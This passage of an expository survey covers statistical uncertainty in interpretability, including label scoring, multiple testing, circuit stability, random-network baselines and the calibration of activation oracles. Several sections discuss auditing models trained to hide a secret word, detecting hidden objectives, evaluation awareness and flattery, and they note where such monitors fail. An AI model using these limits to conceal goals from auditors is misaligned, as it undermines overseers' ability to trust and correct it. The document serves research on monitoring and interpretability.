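In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (October 2026) show how to report this uncertainty for individual labels. They studied OpenVLA, a model that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. The model succeeded in about half of 500 runs on ten simulated household tasks. They then trained an autoencoder on its activations, picked features that were unusually active in successes or failures, and had a model that reads images describe what the robot was doing when each feature's activation rose.

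The team tested 12 descriptions, each for one feature in one task. Given only a description, a judge model rated about 24 new video clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.87. The interval for a single description was about ±0.2.

An interval of about ±0.2 is wide enough to change the conclusion about most of the descriptions. The description "open gripper approaching the not-yet-grasped middle moka pot" scored 0.42, so its interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.62. It could describe the opposite of what the feature responds to, be uninformative, or even be slightly useful. A description that scored 0.72 could be anywhere from nearly worthless to excellent. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clips, so narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 96 clips, and ±0.05 nearly 400.

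Rogers and colleagues also gave the judge descriptions that belonged to other features. These shuffled descriptions averaged 0.58, a little above guessing, because different features on the same task often involve similar movements. A description about placing a book in a desk organizer scored 0.97, but a shuffled one scored 0.92 on the same clips, so the original description is accurate but not specific to its feature. For the moka pot feature whose description scored 0.42, the shuffled description scored 0.95, so the pipeline had produced a much better description but assigned it to a different feature.

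The real descriptions beat the shuffled ones for 11 of the 12 pairs, by 0.17 on average. The interval for this advantage is 0.10 to 0.24 if we treat the 12 pairs as fixed, but −0.01 to 0.35 if we treat them as a sample from a wider population of features. Rogers and colleagues conclude that they have validated the method in aggregate, and treat the individual descriptions as hypotheses. This is sensible, because 12 noisy results together can show that a method usually works even when none of them settles whether a particular description is right.

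### Ten thousand labels at once

The problem gets worse when a pipeline tests thousands of labels and keeps those that do well. Suppose a label passes if its AUROC is at least 0.75 on 12 active and 12 inactive clips. This means the active clip must get the higher rating in at least 108 of the 144 possible pairs of one active and one inactive clip. A label whose ratings are unrelated to the feature passes about 1.9% of the time.

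A worthless label has about a 1.9% chance of passing, which is a reasonable risk for a single label. But across 10,000 worthless labels, about 190 would pass and appear in the results with respectable scores. Rogers and colleagues tested only 12 descriptions, and seven reached 0.75, far more than the roughly 0.2 expected by chance.

The share of passing labels that are worthless depends on how many of the 10,000 labels are good. Suppose a good label has a true AUROC of 0.85, which gives it about a 90% chance of passing. If 1,000 labels are good, about 900 good ones and 171 worthless ones pass, so 16% of the passing labels are worthless. If only 100 are good, about 90 good ones and 188 worthless ones pass, so 68% are worthless.

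These figures assume that a worthless label does no better than guessing. A vague label can beat guessing without describing its own feature, as the shuffled robot descriptions did. If such a label has a true AUROC of 0.58, it passes roughly 8% of the time, so about 800 out of 10,000 such labels would pass.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a pipeline writes many candidate labels for one unit. If 25 worthless candidates had independent scores, the chance that at least one reached 0.75 would be 38%. Similar candidates tested on the same clips aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but the winning score is still too high on average. The fix is to score the winner again on new texts and publish only the second score.

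Fresh or larger tests also work well for a whole dictionary:

| Test | Clips per label | Worthless labels that pass, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 active and 12 inactive clips | 24 | 190 |
| The same, then a second test on new clips | 24, plus 24 for each label that passes | 4 |
| 24 active and 24 inactive clips | 48 | 15 |
| 48 active and 48 inactive clips | 96 | 0.1 |

The second test adds little work because most labels never reach it, but it rejects some good labels. A label with a true AUROC of 0.85 passes both rounds only about 80% of the time.

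Another remedy is to raise the passing score. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of labels, so a 5% risk of even one false pass becomes a limit of 0.0005% for each label. With 12 clips in each group, a label would have to rank at least 140 of the 144 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.97. That would exclude nearly all worthless labels, but also most good ones.

A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of worthless labels among those that pass. Suppose a worthless label passes the cutoff 0.5% of the time. At most about 50 of 10,000 worthless labels would pass, so if 1,000 labels pass in total, no more than about 5% of them should be worthless. This suits a public database, where a few bad labels are tolerable as long as readers know the rate. If a safety monitor depends on one label, a larger test of that label is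 better.

### Stopping early and searching for failures

The calculations so far assume that researchers fix the size of the test in advance and run it once. In practice, researchers look at early results, stop when they seem convincing, or search for failures. Checking a result at ten evenly spaced points and stopping as soon as it looks significant raises a nominal 5% false-positive rate to about 19%.

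Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a method that remains valid under these habits. It is designed for experiments that change a model's activations and measure the effect on its output. The first step is to name the exact average that the experiment estimates:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

$X$ is an input from a stated collection $D$, $I$ is a change to the model's activations chosen by a stated rule $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1.

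In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He then tested whether it still behaved like the original when he replaced some of those units' activations with values from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, the same network agreed only 69% of the time. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only "fidelity" omits the swap probability readers need to interpret the score.

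The second step is an interval. For a test of fixed size $n$, a simple bound puts the average within

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed value with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, 24 tests give ±0.28, and getting down to ±0.05 takes 738. But this guarantee holds only for a single look at a test whose size was fixed in advance.

Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every step at once, so the guarantee holds whenever someone chooses to stop. The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th a share proportional to $1/n^2$. The stronger guarantee requires a wider interval, which after 2,000 tests is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for an interval computed once, at a planned stopping point.

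A more efficient version, based on betting, recovers most of that loss. For each possible value of the average, it tracks an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is right, the gambler is unlikely ever to multiply the starting money by 20, so the method rules out a value once its gambler does. When scores vary little, the method rules out wrong values quickly and the interval becomes narrow. In an experiment on GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested whether 13 components account for the model's ability to pick the right name in a sentence. The simple version needed 1,875 tests to establish that they recover at least 90% of the behaviour on average, and the betting version needed 102.

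The method also lets the evaluator search deliberately for failures. At each step, the evaluator draws from a mixture of the original rule and any other rule, such as one that favours changes that have caused failures before. Weights then correct for the oversampling, as in the image-rating study described earlier, so the result still estimates the original average. Asiaee found that favouring past failures helped to show that a poor explanation was poor, at least compared with a fixed search rule, but made confirming a good one slower than ordinary sampling.

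Asiaee developed the interval for interventions, but it only needs a score between 0 and 1, so it could also apply to labels. For a label, the average might be the share of random Wikipedia passages on which a scorer using the label correctly predicts whether the feature fires. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a chosen average accurately but can't show that the average was the right one to choose.

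### Explanations made of many parts

Some explanations identify a circuit instead of labelling a single component. A circuit is a small part of a network, usually a set of connections between components, that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits change when the data or settings change.

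Discovery methods usually score each connection by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from an altered input and measuring how much the model's output changes. They average these scores over many inputs and keep the most important connections. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the scores exactly for GPT-2 small, a typical connection's score varied from input to input by about half its average. With a popular fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the average.

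Next they repeated the whole discovery process on 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs. Each sample is the same size as the original dataset and is drawn from it at random, so some inputs appear more than once and others not at all. Across three language models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56 on the same scale as $J_k$. Two circuits of 100 connections with that overlap would share about 72. Paraphrased prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.80.

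Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On a task about predicting a later year, one configuration found a circuit of 10 connections in a small Llama model, while the most typical circuit across seven configurations had 28. The two circuits shared only three connections. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so they scored about the same on the usual measure of quality.

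More data would reduce sampling noise, but it may not make these circuits converge. If two different circuits explain the behaviour equally well, more tests of a similar kind won't distinguish them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues say that unstable results are consistent with it but don't prove it, because approximation error and small samples also cause instability.

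They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. They studied only one family of discovery methods on three simple tasks. Their overlap measure also counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score badly if its outer connections change. Publishing how often each connection appeared across the resamplings would show readers which parts of the explanation are stable enough to rely on.

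### Dead salmons and random baselines

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance, as the 190 worthless labels did.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a harder form. It describes a test in which a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the network's internal patterns correlated with whether the review was positive. Those correlations disappear after a correction for multiple tests. But a simple classifier trained on the network's activations also predicted sentiment better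 than chance, and such a correction does not explain that result.

An explanation method can beat chance even on a random network, probably because the network still passes on information about its input. For example, different words produce different activations, and some words are more common in positive reviews, so the activations carry information about whether a review is positive. Beating chance therefore shows only that the information is present, which is true of almost any network that reads the text. To support a claim about what a model learned, the method has to score higher on that model than on a comparable random network.

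The test is simple. Apply the method to the trained network and to $B$ randomized copies, and count how many copies score at least as high:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

A trained network that scores higher than all 20 randomized copies has a $p$ of 1/21, just under 0.05. Instead of randomizing the whole network, researchers can re-randomize a single block, rotate the activations at one layer at random, or shuffle the labels as Rogers and colleagues did. Each baseline rules out a different alternative explanation, so a report should specify which baseline it used. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar, since two incompatible explanations can both beat a random network. It also exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses to test later.

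Sparse autoencoders have their own version of this problem. Earlier researchers had found seemingly interpretable features in language models with random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

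- a frozen decoder, where the directions stay at their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, where each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start;
- a frozen encoder, where the encoder's weights stay at their random starting values, and training can change only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature fires.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each autoencoder and tested the labels on 50 active and 50 random inactive texts. The main accuracy figure was 0.87 for the restricted autoencoders and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Some features from the restricted autoencoders had clear labels, such as one about words for kindness and positive traits. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs reconstructed the data fairly well but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true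 features.

The restricted autoencoders are less random than the word "frozen" suggests. The high accuracy came from the soft-frozen kind, in which a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions at that point in the model, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could still change the directions a lot. The encoder could also learn when each feature fires, which is what a label describes. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features had an accuracy above 0.7.

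The experiment refutes the idea that a high label score proves an autoencoder has found the concepts the model really uses. The labels can still be correct about when features fire. For example, a feature with a partly random direction can fire reliably on words for kindness, and a label that says so is accurate. The experiment also doesn't show that trained autoencoders have found nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method itself. Their test used random inactive texts, the easiest kind. Harder comparison texts might separate trained features from random ones more clearly, but the study didn't try them.

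## Can the explainer say how sure it is?

Repeated tests show how far to trust a score, but they take many model calls for each explanation. Far fewer calls would be needed if the explainer could attach a reliable confidence to its own answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether four models that answer questions about another model's activations could do this. The confidence the models wrote down was useless, but the probabilities they assigned to possible answers were often informative.

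### Two ways for a confidence to be wrong

Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given at 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the main measure that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. To compute it, sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

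$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose an explainer gives 100 answers. It states a confidence of 0.9 for 60 of them, and 30 of those are right. It states 0.3 for the other 40, and 12 of those are right.

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{60}{100}\,|0.5 - 0.9| + \frac{40}{100}\,|0.3 - 0.3| = 0.24$$

All of the error comes from the answers at 0.9. The answers at 0.3 are mostly wrong, but they are perfectly calibrated.

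The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example it is 0.33. Lower is better for both measures.

An explainer can easily get a low calibration error (ECE) without its confidence being useful. This explainer was right 42 times out of 100, so if it had stated 0.42 every time, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use that confidence to decide which answers to believe. AUROC detects this problem because it measures the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. The table compares four ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers.

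| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3, as above | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.42 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 instead of 0.9, and 0.3 as before | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 for every correct answer, 0.8 for every wrong one | 0.51 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The last row has a perfect ranking, but anyone who trusts its 0.8 will be wrong every time. The second row has perfect calibration but no ranking. A report therefore needs both ECE and AUROC. The Brier score responds to both faults, but a poor score doesn't show which one caused it.

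A model's stated probabilities can be poorly calibrated and still help distinguish the problems it will solve from those it won't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then state a probability for each. The probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures the model went on to resolve.

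### Calibration research from 2017 to 2026

Guo and colleagues found that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. The average confidence of a 5-layer image classifier closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer one was more accurate but much too confident. One likely reason is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

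Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw score $z$ by a number $T$ before converting it to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Choosing $T$ requires answers known to be right or wrong. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this rescaling leaves accuracy unchanged. When each answer has a single confidence, rescaling also preserves the ranking, so it can improve the ECE but not the AUROC.

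Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with the options listed and measured the probability that each model assigned to each option. The largest models were well calibrated, although the result depended on how the researchers formatted the questions.

Models did much worse when they stated their confidence in words. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) asked three OpenAI models to explain their answers to maths and common-sense questions and to rate their confidence in each explanation. The rating was almost always 100%, and averaged 94.46%. The models were explaining their own answers rather than activations, but in either case a rating that rarely changes would not help readers tell which explanations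 to trust.

Tanneru and colleagues also reworded each question ten ways, or sampled several answers to it, and measured how consistent the explanations were. Explanations of correct answers were more consistent on average. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because none of the ten comparisons for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant.

Not all newer models report 100% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. The benchmark also shows that newer models are not always better calibrated. Both papers test models that answer ordinary questions from text, which is a more familiar task for a model than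 reading activations.

### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question.
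3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The addition in the third step follows this formula, where $r_k$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $k$ and $h_k$ is the target model's:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k + s\,\lVert r_k \rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k \rVert}$$

The double bars denote a vector's length, and $s$ is a strength setting, normally 1. If $r_k$ has length 50 and $h_k$ has length 400, the formula shrinks $h_k$ to length 50 before adding it. The target model therefore contributes only a direction, at a size the oracle can handle. The researchers add the activation to $r_k$ because overwriting $r_k$ made the oracle's activations grow enormously during training.

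Karvonen and colleagues train the oracle on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about the target model's instructions, makes yes-or-no judgements about a text, and predicts the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of these tasks teaches it to express doubt, and they warn that it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

### Five ways to get a confidence

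Torrielli and colleagues tested whether anyone can tell which of an oracle's answers are right. Their target model has learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle has to name the word from the model's activations alone. Each answer is clearly right or wrong, so no judge is needed.

The test used 20 secret words, each with its own copy of the target model. Every word was combined with 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and three questions for the oracle. This gave 6,000 samples per method on each of four oracles, built on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. Without activations, an oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

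They compared five methods:

- **Answer probability.** The oracle writes an answer, and the confidence is the probability it assigned to the tokens of the answer word.
- **Agreement.** The oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness. The most common answer wins, and its share of the 20 is the confidence.
- **Written number.** The researchers ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
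- **Scored labels.** They ask the same thing but allow only five replies, from "very low" to "very high". The confidence is the probability that the oracle assigns to "very high".
- **Listed candidates.** They compute the oracle's probability for each of the 20 possible words and rescale the results to add up to 1. The top word is the answer, and its share is the confidence.

The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four oracles.

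| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed candidates | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement, standard randomness | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Scored labels | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Written number | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence number an oracle writes does not indicate whether its answer is right. An oracle that always wrote "100" would have an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate, and all four oracles had an ECE within 0.015 of their error rates. The oracle built on Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" on essentially every sample. The one built on Qwen3.6-27B gave slightly higher numbers to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

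Asking the oracle the same question but measuring the probability it assigns to each of five labels works much better. The most likely label was "very high" almost every time, so an oracle that could only write its top choice would again look certain. The useful information was in the probabilities of the other four labels. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that the oracles inherit their tendency to write high numbers from the chat models they are built on.

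Listed candidates had the best AUROC on every oracle. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of those answers, at least nine in ten were correct. The 6,000 samples have limited variety because they cover only 20 secret words, with 300 samples for each. But when the researchers resampled whole words, prompts and questions, listed candidates still did better than answer probability and agreement, and the written number still did worse, in at least 98% of resamples.

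The Gemma oracles are another example of why one measure isn't enough. On Gemma-2-9B, answer probability has an ECE of only 0.04 but an AUROC of 0.67. Its Brier score is 0.162, and always stating the oracle's average accuracy of 22% would score 0.170, so the confidence adds very little. On Gemma-3-27B, listed candidates have a worse ECE, 0.13, but an AUROC of 0.96, which makes them far more useful for deciding which answers to check.

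### Why a list of candidates helps

When the oracles answered freely and got it wrong, 98% to 100% of the time they wrote something like "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing at all, rather than one of the other 19 words. On the same samples, choosing from listed candidates gave the right word 32% to 48% of the time.

Generic words take probability away from the right answer. In an invented example, the oracle gives 0.60 to "secret", 0.20 to "password", 0.03 to the correct word, "moon", and 0.01 in total to the other 19 candidates. Without the candidate list, it writes "secret". When its answer is restricted to the 20 candidates, it chooses "moon" with a confidence of 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. The oracle had useful information about the word, but not enough to make "moon" its first choice without the list.

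A weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the list contains the right answer. If the secret word were "river", and "river" were not on the list, the oracle would still answer "moon" with a confidence of 0.75. In the experiment, the list always contained the right answer, so the results don't show how the method behaves with an incomplete list.

Some audit questions have a complete list of possible answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the target model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". The paper compares the oracle's scores for the two words, and repeats the question with the words swapped in case the oracle favours the one it read last.

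For other questions, the best method depends on what the auditor has. Torrielli and colleagues recommend the following:

| The auditor has | Recommended confidence |
|---|---|
| A list of possible answers | Score every candidate |
| No list, but some labelled examples | Agreement with tuned randomness, or a rescaled answer probability |
| Neither | Agreement with standard randomness |

The randomness setting needs tuning because agreement doesn't automatically match the probability that an answer is correct. On Gemma-2-9B, the ECE of agreement was 0.61 at the lowest setting, where the oracle mostly repeated itself. It was 0.18 at the standard setting and 0.04 at the best one, although accuracy barely changed. The researchers pick the setting at which average agreement on the labelled examples matches accuracy on them. Five labelled words were enough to get fairly close to the best setting,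 and ten sampled answers gave most of the benefit of 20.

Rescaling the answer probability takes less compute because it needs one answer instead of 20. But a rescaled confidence can look better than it is. When the researchers fitted a standard two-parameter rescaling on a random half of the samples, even the written number had an ECE below 0.02 on the other half, because the rescaling had simply learned the average accuracy. The half used for fitting also included every secret word. When they fitted the rescaling on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE of answer probability on Qwen3-8B was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the random split. Confidence scores intended for new questions should therefore be tested on them.

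### Vague answers and nearby text

Most questions about activations don't have one-word answers. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked Qwen3 oracles what a model was unsure about while it worked through reasoning problems. A language model judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague or generic. A typical one was "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which would fit almost any maths problem.

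More specific answers were often wrong. When the target model was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle reported that the model was considering the letters in "BANANA". On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned eggs laid by hens.

Calibrated confidence wouldn't solve the problem of vagueness, and might even hide it. An answer that fits almost every problem will usually be correct, so its calibrated confidence should be higher than that of a specific, useful answer. An oracle could improve its calibration and its accuracy by becoming vaguer. Anyone who reports confidence for free-text answers therefore also needs to report how specific the answers are.

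Correct and specific answers can also mislead, because the oracle may have reconstructed the text around the activations and answered from that text. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. It is a natural shortcut for a model that spent much of its training predicting nearby words. If the target model has just written "modular arithmetic", an oracle can report uncertainty about modular arithmetic without detecting any uncertainty.

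To test for this, they collected 54 neutral snippets, such as "That means we only need to", from reasoning about complete puzzles. They then inserted the same snippets into reasoning about versions of the puzzles with key information missing. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of cases for the complete puzzles and 57% for the incomplete ones. It gave the same answer in 53 of the 54 pairs.

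Another test changed a mistake earlier in the reasoning but kept the words at the measured point the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before that point. The test was small, and repeating a keyword doesn't prove that the oracle used no other information.

A third possibility is that the oracle answers from its own knowledge. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle detected censorship about as often without activations as with them, or more often. The later workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends that every evaluation include tasks the oracle can't solve from nearby text and a run without activations.

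The secret-word game passes both checks, because the word isn't in the text and an oracle without activations can't beat 5%. Torrielli and colleagues found that some wrong answers copied words from the prompt, and that confidence measured by answer probability or agreement was usually lower for these than for correct answers. In tasks where the nearby text contains the right answer, confidence can only indicate that the answer is likely to be true, not that the oracle found it in the target model's internal state.

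### Keeping only the answers that agree

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used agreement between repeated answers as a filter. On a version of the secret-word game, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This left 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of the kept answers were correct.

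Out of 100 questions, the filter keeps about 18 correct answers and one wrong one. If the sampled answers are about as accurate as the single ones, it also discards roughly 28 correct answers. This suits an auditor who wants a few solid leads, but not a monitor that must not miss anything. A discarded answer should count as "no answer", not as evidence that nothing is there.

Agreement can also be misleading in a way that more sampling won't fix. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what number the target model was about to produce, and it gave "10" or "12" for problem after problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. They didn't measure agreement across repeated samples, but an oracle that gives the same few answers so often could easily repeat the same wrong number eight times out of ten.

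Bauer and colleagues found a similar pattern with yes-or-no questions. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. But when they compared how much probability it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83, which means the probabilities separated flattering from non-flattering cases well.

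They argue that this explains most of the poor result that Jakkli and colleagues reported for flattery. That may be only partly right, because Jakkli and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60, not accuracies, and a habit of answering "No" lowers AUROC only if it is computed from the bare answers. The two tests also used different models and data, and the earlier one had only 20 examples. As with scored labels, it is better to use the oracle's probabilities than to rely on the word it writes.

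### The auditor with no list and no labelled examples

An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective can't list the candidates and has no examples of it. Torrielli and colleagues think this is the most important case for auditing, and the hardest. They suggest a good ranking matters more here than a calibrated probability, because the auditor can check the most confident answers first. Answer probability and agreement both had an AUROC of at least 0.67 without any labels. At 0.67, a wrong answer still outranks a right one in about one pair out of three.

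Even those results benefited from labelled data. For three of the four oracles, the researchers chose which layer to read by testing where the oracle was most accurate, which requires knowing the secret words. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% at the best of the three layers the oracle was trained on and 6% at the middle one. An auditor without labels might pick the middle layer, and the results don't show how well confidence works there.

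The auditor could make labelled examples by training copies of the target model to hide known secrets, as in the game, and then tune the method on those. It's unclear how well the tuned method would work on a real hidden objective. Even among single words, accuracy on Qwen3-8B ranged from 12% for "rock" to 83% for "moon", and on Gemma-2-9B the oracle never found "wave" or "song".

Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find. Training a model on a narrow behaviour can shift its activations in a consistent direction, and Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles are very sensitive to such shifts. When they added a faint "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle's output included references to the sea and adventure before the model's own text visibly changed. Confidence estimates tuned on planted secrets would then be too high for objectives a model learned in ordinary training.

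When the agreement rate has not been calibrated, it is safer to report the raw result, such as "16 of 20 answers agreed; we have not calibrated this for hidden objectives", than to turn it into "80% likely".

### Is a detection score a probability?

Labels for neurons and features usually come without a stated confidence, and some prompts forbid hedging. Many labels do have a detection score, but a score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that the label is right.

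The score only measures how well one label sorts a particular set of passages, not how sure the explainer is. Even the label "the word stop" gets a perfect 1.00 when the inactive passages are random.

The chance that a label is right also depends on what "right" means. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a collection in which more than 100 features have the label "plural nouns". For one of these features, a score of 0.95 is evidence that the label predicts when the feature fires, but not that it distinguishes the feature from the others, because detection scoring never compares them. A label with that score could therefore have a high probability of being right in the first sense and a low probability in the second.

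To turn scores into probabilities, researchers need calibration data, which are labels they have already put through a stricter test. If 70 of 100 labels that scored between 0.9 and 1.0 pass that test, a new label in that range gets a confidence of 0.7. The high, medium and low ratings that some explainers give their own labels would need to be calibrated in the same way.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated the plausibility of an agent's explanations for 40 features. The agent's automatic score agreed with one rater's pass-or-fail verdicts on 38 features and with the other's on 37. With so few features, 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Plausibility is also a weaker standard than accuracy, since a label can seem plausible and still be too broad.

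A useful data set would have to be larger. For a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points in each of five score ranges, it would need about 100 labels per range, or 500 in total. The strict test would be the bigger expense. *Beyond Top Activations* includes a plan in which two raters check each of 90 images per label, at $0.72 per label, or $360 for 500 labels. But 90 inputs can't show whether a label for a rare feature is too broad. By the earlier calculation, establishing a precision of even 50% takes about 3,300 inactive passages per label. For 500 labels, that is about 280 million tokens of automated scoring, plus hand checks of the scorer. A well-funded lab could afford this once for a widely used pipeline, but not for every new set of features.

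The resulting table would apply only to the pipeline that produced it, including the scoring formula. Chen recomputed the scores of 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia's stored verdicts and got an average of 0.838, while the displayed scores averaged 0.845. Applying Neuronpedia's formula to another field in the same records gave 0.821. Even these small differences could move a label from one range to the next, and changing the inactive passages or the explainer would matter far more. The features used to check the table should also come from layers not used to build it, because some of the oracles' rescaled confidences carried over badly to new words.

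Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer guarantees that don't require a collection of checked labels. For a method that picks the best of $|C|$ candidate labels on $n$ random images, all the measured accuracies are within this distance of their true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

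At 95% confidence and 1,000 images, the distance is 0.04 for a single label chosen in advance and 0.07 for the best of 1,000 candidates. For AUROC, the distance also depends on how common the concept is. With 10,000 images and one label, the distance is 0.03 if half the images show the concept and 0.43 if only ten do.

These bounds concern the score, so a label can have a precise score and still be a poor description. Yan and colleagues also repeat the search on resampled images to produce a set of labels, with a guaranteed probability that the set contains the right one. A reader would then see "one of these three labels, with 95% confidence", which is closer to what they want to know than a bound on the score. The method was developed for image models with a fixed list of concepts and, as with listing candidates for an oracle, the set can't contain the right concept if it isn't on the list.

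## Which statements in a free-text reading of activations can be relied on?

Each answer in the secret-word game was either right or wrong, so one confidence score per answer was enough. But a free-text reading may contain ten claims, some true and some invented. Researchers who checked such readings against the text found that statements about the general topic are correct most often, while most names, quotations and other details are wrong. Statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and there is little evidence on how accurate they are.

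### How a natural language autoencoder works

Most of this evidence concerns natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two modified copies of the target model:

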